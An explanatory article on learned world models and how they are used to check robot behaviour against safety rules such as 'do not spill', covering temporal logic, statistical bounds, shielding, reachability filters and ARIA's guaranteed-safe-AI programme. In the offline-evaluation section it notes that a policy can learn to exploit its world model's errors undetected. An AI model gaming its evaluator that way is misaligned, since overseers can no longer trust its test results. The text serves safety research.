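# World models in machine learning: checking learned behaviour against rules, and reliability outside the training data

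## What a world model is

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. Engineers train one on recordings of an agent's observations, its actions and what followed. Given a description of the current situation and a proposed action, the trained model predicts the result. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use these predictions to compare actions before taking any of them. The predictions can also help check whether a behaviour will break a stated safety rule. This check depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and the training data cover only some situations.

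Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup of water across a table under the rule "do not spill". Its policy, the learned mapping from observations to actions, outputs a movement. Before the arm moves, a world model predicts where the cup and the water will end up, and another program checks the prediction for spilt water. The reliability of this check depends on what information about the water the model keeps, and on whether its training data includes the arm moving a similar cup at a similar speed.

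### One prediction step and one rollout

The arm has no direct access to the true state of the kitchen, which would include the velocity of every joint and the shape of the moving water surface. It has observations (camera images, joint readings) and a record of its own commands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, define a world model for this situation in two parts. An encoder compresses the history $h_t$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$ into a latent state $z_t$, a compact internal description of the situation:

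$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

A transition model then gives the probability of what comes next for a chosen action:

$$(z_{t+1},\, r_t,\, c_t,\, o_{t+1}) \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid z_t,\, a_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from the distribution", $\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters, $r_t$ for the reward and $c_t$ for a safety cost. The survey's version also predicts events such as the end of the task. For the cup, the reward might measure progress across the table, and the cost might be 1 if water leaves the cup during the step and 0 otherwise. A model need not produce all of these outputs, and much of the difference between kinds of world model is in which outputs they omit.

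The encoder needs the history because a single image can show a tilted cup but not whether the water is moving towards the rim or away from it. If the cup is opaque, only earlier frames show how full it is. The latent state summarises this history, and the summary may be enough for one purpose but not for another. A full cup and a half-full cup that cross the table in the same time earn the same reward, so a model that only has to predict reward can treat them alike, even though the speed at which the arm can safely move is different for each.

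One prediction step then goes as follows (the numbers are invented). The encoder turns the last second of images and commands into a list of a few hundred numbers. The policy proposes a short acceleration to the left. The transition model takes the list and the acceleration and returns a distribution over next latent states, in which states with spilt water have a total probability of 1%. If the model has a decoder, it can turn a predicted latent state into an image. The 1% may come from randomness in the environment, if water really spills on one such movement in a hundred. It may also come from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of data, if the recordings contain only three such movements. The safety survey distinguishes these two sources.

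A rollout repeats the step. The program draws one next latent state from the distribution, treats it as though it were real, feeds it back in with the next action, and continues for $H$ steps:

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1:t+H} \mid z_t,\, a_{t:t+H-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{H-1} p_\theta(z_{t+k+1} \mid z_{t+k},\, a_{t+k})$$

Thrun, Möller and Linden described this procedure in 1990 as a chain of copies of one model network. Each copy after the first receives the state predicted by the previous copy and the next action in the plan. The chain produces a sequence of predicted rewards, which together measure how good the plan is. Thrun and colleagues also stated that the chain assumes each predicted state is a good estimate of the real one. The chain receives no new observations that could correct a poor estimate.

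The assumption matters a good deal for rules like "do not spill", which a single bad step can break. At ten steps a second, a five-second carry takes 50 steps. If the true chance of a spill is 1% at every step, regardless of earlier steps, the arm spills on about 40% of carries. A model that puts the chance at 0.1% per step predicts about 5%, so an error of less than one percentage point per step makes a poor plan look tolerable.

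### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it. Such a model need not look like the thing it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, resembled the tide only in how its output rose and fell. Craik added that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

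In 1990 Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* applied the idea using two recurrent neural networks (networks with a memory of earlier inputs). The model network predicts the next inputs from the current ones and the agent's action, including special inputs that signal "pain" or "pleasure". The control network learns to avoid pain by tracing it back through the model network's predictions. A year later Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* combined learning, planning and quick reaction in one agent. Its abstract calls the planner's learned world models "ofttimes incorrect".

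Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) brought the term into deep learning with *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 runs of a simulated car race with a driver acting at random. They then trained an encoder to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network to predict the distribution of the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and the network's own memory. This world model did not predict reward or cost. A controller with only 867 parameters steered the car. Using the encoder's output alone, it averaged 632 points over 100 random trials, with a standard deviation of 251. When it also received the recurrent network's memory, it averaged 906, with a standard deviation of 21, which is above the 900 points at which the task counts as solved. In a second experiment, they trained an agent for the video game Doom entirely on a world model's predictions.

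### What different models predict and what they leave out

**Latent state-space models** predict the next latent state and usually the reward. PlaNet used one to plan from camera pixels. Dreamer and its successors train a policy on rollouts in latent space, and DayDreamer applied the method to physical robots. Much of their appeal is efficiency. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) avoids generating images, on the grounds that pixel-level video is slow to produce and draws the model towards irrelevant details. But the training objective determines which details the model treats as irrelevant. A film of water on a table occupies a few faint pixels, and an encoder that drops them loses almost no image accuracy. The safety survey warns that a latent state can lose a hazard in compression or encode a safe and an unsafe situation identically,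 and that an auditor may have trouble detecting these failures.

**Value-equivalent models** predict only what a planner needs to choose well. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns the transitions, rewards, values and promising moves used in its tree search, without reconstructing observations. In the cup example, what the model must represent depends on the reward. If the designers reward speed but forget to penalise spills, the model need not represent the water.

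**Joint-embedding predictors** follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns the present and future observations into embeddings (lists of numbers), and a predictor estimates the future embedding from the present one. Training minimises the error between the predicted and actual future embeddings, without comparing pixels. It also needs a safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. In *World Models*, a survey of architectures and applications, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) include Meta's V-JEPA 2 among the large pretrained models that robots can plan with. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels with two loss terms. Since these systems don't predict images, a person cannot simply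 look at the forecast, and the systems may omit details that are hard to predict, such as individual droplets.

**Generators of video and interactive scenes** predict the observations themselves. Google DeepMind's Genie learned controllable environments from unlabelled video. Genie 3 (August 2025) produces scenes from text prompts that a user can explore in real time, and in February 2026 Waymo adapted it to simulate camera and lidar data for rare driving situations. The output is easy to inspect, which helps when checking a rule, but realistic pictures can hide wrong physics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, add that most video models keep no separate state and use the history of frames instead, which takes more computing resources as the video gets longer. They also point out that text prompts can make the cause of an event ambiguous.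 A generated apple may fall because of the dynamics the model has learned, or only because the prompt contains the word "falls". Similarly, the water could stay in the cup because the prompt mentions a careful robot.

**Object and occupancy models** predict where things are. OccWorld forecasts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car will be occupied. These models represent geometry explicitly, so a program can test a rule about distance directly. They are weak on anything the representation leaves out and on objects that are rare or hidden from view. A model that tracks the cup only as a solid with a position and an angle can forecast the tilt exactly, but it can't predict what the water will do.

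These families overlap, and the newest systems mix them. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a family of open-weight models released in June 2026, combines physical reasoning, simulation and action generation. Such combinations are attractive because, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a single network can learn both to choose actions and to predict their consequences, since both are conditional distributions of the same joint distribution over actions and observations. The safety survey describes a drawback: if the same parameters and data produce both the action and the forecast of its result, one gap in the data can make both wrong, and the forecast is no longer an independent check.

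### Explicit models, implicit models and the quarrel over the name

All the systems above have a part that an outside program can query. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such models explicit. It calls a model implicit if its predictive structure is inside a policy or a representation, with no separate function for running simulations. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, classes large language models as implicit, along with vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions directly to robot movements.

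Papers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses "explicit" for simulators with hand-written dynamics and "implicit" for learned models, often neural networks. Dreamer is therefore implicit by this definition, although it is explicit by the tutorial's. The tutorial's distinction is more useful for checking rules, because checking requires a way to find out what would follow from an action the agent has not taken. The distinction between written and learned dynamics also matters because, according to the safety survey, a physics simulator can come with stated conditions of validity, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises.

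The argument that a language model contains a world model starts from its training text, which, as Zhu points out, is full of events, actions and consequences. A sentence about a waiter who trips with a tray of coffee continues with the coffee on the floor, so predicting the next word can amount to predicting an outcome. A user can also ask a language model what would happen and get an answer, which makes these models hard to classify under any definition based on whether one can query the dynamics. Whether training on text produces a world model is an empirical question, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the findings as mixed and the term as lacking a precise definition.

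Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to supply one, and they looked for it in the network's internals. Translated to the cup, their criterion is roughly this. Let $\alpha$ be the camera that turns the kitchen into pixels, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns pixels into internal activations. The network contains a world model of the water level if some simple function $g$, such as a weighted sum, reads the level off the activations:

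$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

where $\varphi$ is the function that takes the real kitchen to its water level, and must itself be simple or at least easy for a person to interpret. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read the level off the raw pixels, since otherwise the information was lying in the data and the network did no work to extract it.

Under this definition, a system can have a world model without being able to predict the effects of actions, and accurate prediction does not prove that it has one. A lookup table could give every next position in noughts and crosses without error, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that the table models the game. They remark in a footnote that the systems of Ha and Schmidhuber and of the Genie team do not necessarily contain a world model under this definition.

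Others define the term by what the predictions are used for. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey centred on robots, require a world model to predict how the environment may evolve, in a form that can support decisions. Under this definition, a video generator counts only if the futures it generates represent an environment in which an agent acts, and a policy that only reacts does not count. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term more broadly, treating every video generation model as an implicit world model with a renderer attached.

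The disagreement is partly about words, because the definitions answer different questions. A robot arm whose activations encode the water level meets Li and colleagues' definition, even if it cannot forecast the result of a sharp turn. The robotics survey's definition requires a correct forecast, which a predictor may produce using many special cases that nobody can interpret. Checking behaviour against rules requires the forecast. But Li and colleagues also make a substantive point, since people often really want to know whether good performance could carry over to situations unlike the test, and a lookup table's performance could not.

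### Four ways of leaving the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of situations and actions in its data. Fitting makes predictions accurate on average over that distribution but does not guarantee accuracy on a different one. New data can differ from the training distribution in at least four ways, and a model that handles one kind of difference may fail on another.

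In Zhu's formulation, each environment $e$, such as a particular kitchen, affects both the dynamics $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, where $s$ is the true state, and the observations $p(o_t \mid s_t, e)$. A new lamp changes how the cup looks but not how the water behaves. Replacing the water with syrup changes how the liquid behaves but may hardly change how it looks, so the first image may not reveal the difference. Schmidhuber warned in 1990 that if designers train the model network first and then freeze it, the system is "bound to fail as soon as the environment changes significantly".

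A situation can also be new because it combines familiar elements in a new way. Suppose the recordings show full cups moving only slowly and empty cups moving fast. A full cup moving fast is then new, although its fill level and speed are each well inside the recorded range. Checking one variable at a time will not reveal this. Collecting more data is of limited help because the number of combinations multiplies with each variable. Ten cups, ten liquids and ten speeds make a thousand cases.

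Policy-induced shift is a departure from the training data that the agent causes by its own choice of actions. For example, a planner might score a thousand candidate movements and pick the one with the lowest predicted risk of a spill. If the model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, the planner will tend to pick a movement whose risk is underestimated. The safety survey names this preference for over-optimistic predictions as one of the ways that model error can lead to unsafe action.

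Schmidhuber described two related problems for a model that keeps learning while the agent acts. The controller can push the model into "a new sub-domain", where further training overwrites what it had learned about the old one. The controller can also settle into repeating one action, so that the model never gets the data that would correct its predictions about the alternatives. A model can still be useful when the controller behaves differently from the one that produced the training data. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model was trained on data from a driver acting at random and was still useful to a much better driver, although that controller trained in the real game and used the model only as a source of features.

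The fourth departure is a longer horizon than the model was trained on. A model trained to predict one step ahead from real states takes its own output as input from the second step of a rollout onwards. That output is slightly wrong, so the next input is slightly unlike anything in the data, and the error can grow. This can happen even if the kitchen and the arm's behaviour stay the same. A 50-step rollout can drift away from the recorded world even if each single-step prediction from a real observation would be accurate. One remedy is to keep rollouts short, as MBPO, a method for training policies on predicted experience, does.

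### Two senses of grounding

Even with a perfect forecast, an engineer must define "spill" in terms of data before checking whether the arm will break the rule. Tying a rule's terms to something measurable is one sense of "grounding". The engineer might start with a predicate, a true-or-false test on a single state, such as "liquid is on the table". The test could use a camera image or a drop in the weight at the wrist. The specification, a version of the rule precise enough for a computer to check, could then require that the predicate is not true at any step between lifting the cup and setting it down. This specification allows water to land on the floor or run down the arm, though anyone in the room would call that a spill.

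Grounding can also mean testing the rule against observations, rather than only using them to give its words a meaning. Suppose the engineer finds water hard to detect and instead limits tilt to 20 degrees. The recordings may then show spills at 12 degrees when the arm jerked, and none at 25 degrees when the cup was half empty. The rule would be wrong in both directions even though the tilt sensor was accurate, and the engineer could use the recordings to correct the rule.

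Craik's account of reasoning includes both, since it starts with translating external events into symbols and ends with recognising whether a prediction has come true.

Both kinds of grounding also depend on what the world model predicts. With a video generator, a program can run its water detector on the predicted frames, although a detector trained on real photographs may misjudge generated ones. With a latent model, someone has to train another classifier to detect "liquid is on the table" from the latent state. If the encoder has discarded the information about the water, no classifier can recover it.

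## How a learned model is used to check behaviour against a rule

To check the cup-carrying robot against the rule "do not spill", an engineer defines a predicate that is true when water has spilt, and trains a program to evaluate it on the world model's predictions. The engineer then writes a formula for when the predicate is allowed to be true. The world model produces rollouts in which the robot's policy chooses the actions, and another program counts the rollouts that violate the formula.

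### From a rule to a formula

Some predicates need no training. Robot simulators such as LIBERO and CALVIN store the position of every object, so a line of code can test whether a cup is on the shelf at the end of a run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, lists these tests as available only in simulation. A world model that predicts images or latent states does not provide object positions, so the engineer has to train a classifier on examples.

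Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, show how to do this in latent space. They take recorded observations with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and pass them through the world model's encoder. A small network $\ell_\mu$ then learns to give the safe latent states $z^+$ a positive score and the unsafe ones $z^-$ a negative score, by minimising

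$$\mathcal{L}(\mu) = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{z^+} \max\big(0,\ \delta - \ell_\mu(z^+)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{z^-} \max\big(0,\ \delta + \ell_\mu(z^-)\big)$$

A safe state adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches $\delta$, and an unsafe state adds nothing once its score falls to $-\delta$. If $\delta$ were zero, a network could reach zero loss by scoring every state zero. The predicate "spilt" is true wherever $\ell_\mu(z) < 0$.

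For a collision rule, an engineer can use the distance to the obstacle in metres as the score, so 0.2 means 20 centimetres. The learned score has no such unit, because training only pushes it past $\delta$ on the correct side. A state that scores 0.5 may be no further from a spill than one that scores 0.3. The labelled examples also determine what the predicate means, including whether a puddle on the floor counts as a spill.

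A predicate describes one moment, but most rules are about a stretch of time. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until". For a carry of $H$ steps, "always not spilt" is

$$\Box_{[0,H]}\ \neg\,\text{spilt}$$

A robot that never moves satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the engineer can add a second requirement, that the cup eventually reaches the shelf:

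$$\Box_{[0,H]}\ \neg\,\text{spilt}\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[0,H]}\ \text{on shelf}$$

Signal temporal logic also assigns each trajectory a number, the satisfaction margin, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Wan and colleagues use the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.3 metres gives a negative margin, and closing at 0.05 metres gives a higher margin than closing at 0.2. The margin for "always" is the margin at the worst moment. For example, if water must always stay below the rim of a container and is 12, 9, 4 and 7 millimetres below it at four successive steps, the margin is 4 millimetres. The margin for "eventually" is the margin at the best moment, and the margin for "and" is the smaller of the two parts' margins. The calculation is the same for a recorded run, a simulated run and a world model's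 prediction.

A predicted margin of 4 millimetres is weak evidence that the rule will be kept if the predictions are often off by 5. Wan and colleagues describe a correction called conformal prediction. The engineer runs the predictor on held-out recordings whose outcomes are known, records each error, and takes a quantile of these errors as an allowance. If the prediction overstated the real margin by less than 3 millimetres in 95% of the held-out runs, the allowance is 3 millimetres, so a predicted margin of 4 passes and one of 2 fails. The allowance is only valid for runs that resemble the held-out ones, so a new policy that moves the arm faster needs new recordings.

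### Counting violations

In each test, the program encodes a starting situation, alternates between the policy and the world model for 50 steps, and evaluates the formula on the predicted trajectory. If it runs 200 tests from starting situations drawn at random from the robot's usual tasks, and the cup spills in 6 of the predicted trajectories, the estimated probability of a spill is 6/200, or 3%.

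Two hundred rollouts are a small sample, and the policy may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky. If $p$ is the probability of a spill per rollout and $\hat{p}$ is the share of spills among $n$ independent rollouts, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

$$P(p \ge \hat{p} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

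$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.996}{400}} \approx 0.087$$

The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 3% + 8.7%, or about 11.7%. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the limit would fall below the true $p$ at most 5% of the time.

The limit is loose because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any value of $p$ and doesn't use the fact that spills are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit of just under 6% for the same count. Running more rollouts also helps, and takes only computing time. About 15,000 rollouts, far more than anyone would want to run with a real arm and water, would bring $\varepsilon$ down to one percentage point.

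However, $p$ is the probability of a spill in the model, which may differ from the probability in the kitchen. If the model's water never sloshes, a million rollouts will produce no spills and a limit very close to zero. To apply the 11.7% limit to the real arm, the engineer has to raise it to allow for errors in the model's predictions. The classifier also makes errors. If it misses one spill in three, a count of 6 spills means the rollouts contained about 9.

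Even a perfect count of violations would not show whether the formula captures what people mean by spilling. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities drawn up around an international conference, uses the standard engineering terms for this distinction. Verification, which includes counting violations, means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means ensuring that the specification and the system meet the needs of the people concerned.

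### Planning, filtering and evaluating

An engineer can put this check inside the planner, between the policy and the motors, or in a test that the policy must pass before deployment.

The planner treats the rule as a constraint. It predicts the results of many candidate action sequences, discards those with more than, say, a 1% chance of a spill, and picks the fastest of the rest. Counting spills as above would take ten million predictions for a thousand candidates with 200 rollouts of 50 steps each, and the arm needs a new decision every tenth of a second. Planners therefore use far fewer samples and shorter horizons, or a safety score that the model predicts directly. The planner also tends to pick candidates whose risk the model underestimates.

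A safety filter checks only the action that the policy has just proposed, so it doesn't require information about how the policy works. Nakamura and colleagues use the same filter on policies that imitate human demonstrations and on a person steering the arm by remote control.

An offline evaluator runs a finished policy in the model and measures how often it succeeds or breaks a rule. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of this evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover the conditions of actual use. A policy trained on rollouts from a model may have learned to exploit that model's errors, and testing the policy in the same model will not reveal them.

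When the evaluator generates video, somebody also has to judge it. Wan and colleagues separate judging whether the policy succeeded in the generated rollout from judging whether a real execution would have had the same outcome. If the second judgement is wrong, a policy can look better than it is. In VeoEval, which runs robot policies inside Google's video model Veo, people score every generated rollout, including those under unusual or deliberately difficult conditions. In GigaWorld-1, people rate rollouts on a four-level scale that combines task success with video fidelity, and a vision-language model is then tuned to reproduce their ratings on a collection too large for people to watch. The tuned model will reproduce any mistakes people make when they judge physics from video, and only comparisons with real robot runs can show how large those mistakes are.

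### Stopping an action before it is too late

A filter has to intervene while some action can still prevent the spill. Two established methods determine when to intervene.

Shielding is a technique from formal verification that Wang and colleagues list as a representative defence at the action and control stage. The engineer describes the environment as a finite set of states, for instance ten levels each of tilt, speed and fill, giving a thousand states. A program deletes all states that violate the rule. It then deletes every state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more to delete. In each remaining state, at least one action keeps the cup within the remaining set, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield lets the policy take any such action and replaces any other.

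A latent space with several hundred dimensions has too many states to list, so a shield there can use sampling instead. It runs the proposed action and the policy's next few actions through the world model, perhaps 20 times, and switches to a cautious fallback if more than one rollout spills. This loses the original shield's guarantee, since 20 samples can miss a rare spill and a short rollout can miss a late one. The rollouts also test only whether this policy would spill, whereas the original shield determines whether any choice of actions could still avoid a spill.

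Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, from control theory, keeps the original question and works with continuous states. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative exactly when the rule is broken. The value of a state is the worst margin that will ever occur from there on if the robot does its best to avoid failure:

$$V(s) = \sup_\pi \inf_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst of the later ones. With dynamics $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, this gives a recursive equation:

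$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Suppose the water is now 20 millimetres below the rim, but the arm is moving so fast that even the gentlest braking leads to a state with a value of −5. Then $V = \min\{20, -5\} = -5$. The value is negative because the cup can no longer be kept from spilling, even though the water is still below the rim. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot that has yanked up the bottom of an open bag of sweets. Nothing has fallen out yet, but slowing down or turning the bag can no longer prevent a spill.

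The same calculation provides the emergency behaviour, which is to choose the action that leads to the state with the highest value. The filter then switches between the task policy and this safety policy:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if } V(s) > 0 \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this form the rule checks only the present state, so it could allow a violent movement that takes the cup from a positive value to a negative one in a single step. Checking the value that follows the proposed action is safer, but requires a function $Q(s,a)$ of both state and action. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can approximate such a function when there are too many dimensions for an exact solution.

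To move the calculation into latent space, Nakamura and colleagues replace the margin with the trained classifier and the known dynamics with the world model:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z,a)}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is needed because the model may predict several possible next states, but averaging over them can hide a danger. If an action leads to a value of +1 nine times out of ten and −5 otherwise, the average is +0.4 and the action counts as safe, despite a 10% chance of a spill. Nakamura and colleagues mention more cautious alternatives, such as taking the worst of several samples.

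In one of their experiments $z$ has 544 dimensions, which rules out an exact solution. They add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1,

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell_\mu(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

which gives the equation a unique solution that repeated updates converge to, and they train a network to approximate it on the world model's rollouts. The robot therefore doesn't have to spill anything new during this training, although the recordings behind the world model must already include failures. The rollouts need some care. A latent state picked at random may correspond to no observation the model has ever encountered, so each rollout in that experiment starts from a recorded observation, and it stops after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

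Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact solution would only assure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Wan and colleagues make a similar point when they sort scoring methods by where the judgement comes from. They place latent safety filters among the methods that rely on a model's own signals. These signals are easy to obtain and available at every step, but they describe the model and are only indirectly connected to what physically happens. Across the survey, a good verdict is weaker evidence when it comes from a method that is easier to apply.

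### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making such checks a condition for deploying powerful AI systems. Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

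One argument against relying on tests alone is that a test result depends on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without an intervention, but that figure stops being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Another argument comes from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

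Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The cup check's world model is a trained black-box simulator, which is Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The check's specification is a logical formula that uses a neural network to recognise spilt water, which is Level 4 out of 7. For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at Level 8 or above on a scale that ends at 10. At Level 9, the verifier's bound never falls below the true probability of failure in the model, whereas the Hoeffding limit may do so in up to 5% of repetitions.

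A supermartingale certificate can give such a bound without sampling. It is a function $B$ that gives every state a number of at least zero. Suppose someone can prove that, until a spill occurs, the expected value of $B$ after the next step is never higher than its present value. If $B$ is also 1 at the start and at least 50 in any state with spilt water, the probability that the cup ever spills is at most 1/50, or 2%. Finding $B$ may be hard and may itself require a neural network, but checking the conditions is easier.

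Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to improve on a black-box world model. Language models could write the model as a probabilistic program, which experts then read and audit. Bayesian methods could maintain a distribution over many candidate models, so that the verifier accounts for disagreement among them. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each. For example, the robot's model might allow a child to approach the table from any side at any speed up to a run.

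One objection is that a model detailed enough to matter would be too large to verify. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. It adds that the limits on verification would remain even if they did, because a prover also needs accurate data about initial conditions.

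Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They expect that proofs from basic physics would take immense computation, and they note that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. To reduce the computation, they propose using a coarser, conservative model. Each coarse state stands for many detailed ones and must allow every outcome that any of them could lead to, so a proof about the coarse model also holds for the detailed one. For the cup, the coarse model might say that water can spill whenever the tilt exceeds 10 degrees, however full the cup is. If the model is very conservative, it may be impossible to prove any useful policy safe, in which case the robot stays switched off and the method fails safely.

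They have three replies to the related worry that the world is too chaotic to model at all. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, this bound is about 95% for a 50-step carry and practically zero for an hour-long task of 36,000 steps. The guarantee is therefore useful only if $\epsilon$ is very small or the task is short, and someone still has to establish $\epsilon$.

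The second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is somewhat persuasive for long-range plans of that kind, but less so for the cup, since a person carries a full cup by watching the water and adjusting, without accurately predicting how its surface will move. A model good enough to act on may also be in a form that nobody can verify. The third reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

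The other main objection is about whether the model itself is correct. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker complains that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

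Proponents again answer that explicit assumptions can be inspected, and they add monitoring at run time. If observations begin to contradict the model, a trustworthy backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. An expert can read a probabilistic program and object to a line of it, but the assumptions of a Level 1 simulator are spread over millions of weights. Monitoring helps if the contradiction appears before the harm, as it would with a slow drift in the arm's calibration, but a first encounter with a cracked cup may give no warning.

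### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could control or advise on things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check each output against a world model and a specification.

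The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains why ARIA stopped selecting a team for an £18 million machine-learning project. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. Dalrymple later became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second funding call for applications that control physical processes, although projects from the first call will continue to their scheduled end.

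In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason: a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The applications now begin with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027.

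World models remain part of the theoretical work. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active projects on event structures as world models, at the University of Bristol, and on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, at the University of Birmingham. Ammann's thesis still includes robots in human environments among the possible applications. But for software, the rules of the programming language already provide much of the world model, so that part doesn't have to be learned from video. Success with software would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but it would be little evidence that a learned model of a kitchen is accurate enough to support a proof.

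### Where the meaning of a rule is kept

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from assuring safety. Assurance means building justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe, including when a sensor degrades or an assumption fails. Zou argues that world models are good at prediction but often leave out what assurance depends on: operating assumptions, limits on acceptable behaviour, bounds on uncertainty and causal dependencies.

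The cup check fits this description. The world model does not mark spills as forbidden. The engineer supplies the labels, the formula, the 1% threshold and the list of conditions under which the arm may operate. Some of this separation is useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately build it into their framework, because it lets people inspect a rule and change it without retraining the model. The separation does harm when the model lacks information that the rule needs, or when nobody has written down the conditions under which the predictions hold.

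The problem Zou raises about causes is harder to fix from outside the model. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how the risk changes when only visibility gets worse. A world model that takes actions as inputs can answer some questions like this, since it predicts what happens if the arm moves faster. It can still get them wrong when the recordings lack the relevant combination, such as a full cup moving fast. Zou proposes models with an explicit causal structure, but the post's argument is conceptual and it reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how much such a structure would improve an actual check.

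## Rules learned from recorded data and tested against it

So far the engineer has written the rule about spilling, and the predictions have come from a network whose assumptions nobody can read. A computer can also use recorded data to find readable statements about how the world behaves, such as "a full cup spills if it tilts by more than 15 degrees". It can propose a statement, test it on logged transitions (each a situation, an action and what followed), and keep or discard it. The statements it keeps can form a world model by themselves or correct a language model's predictions.

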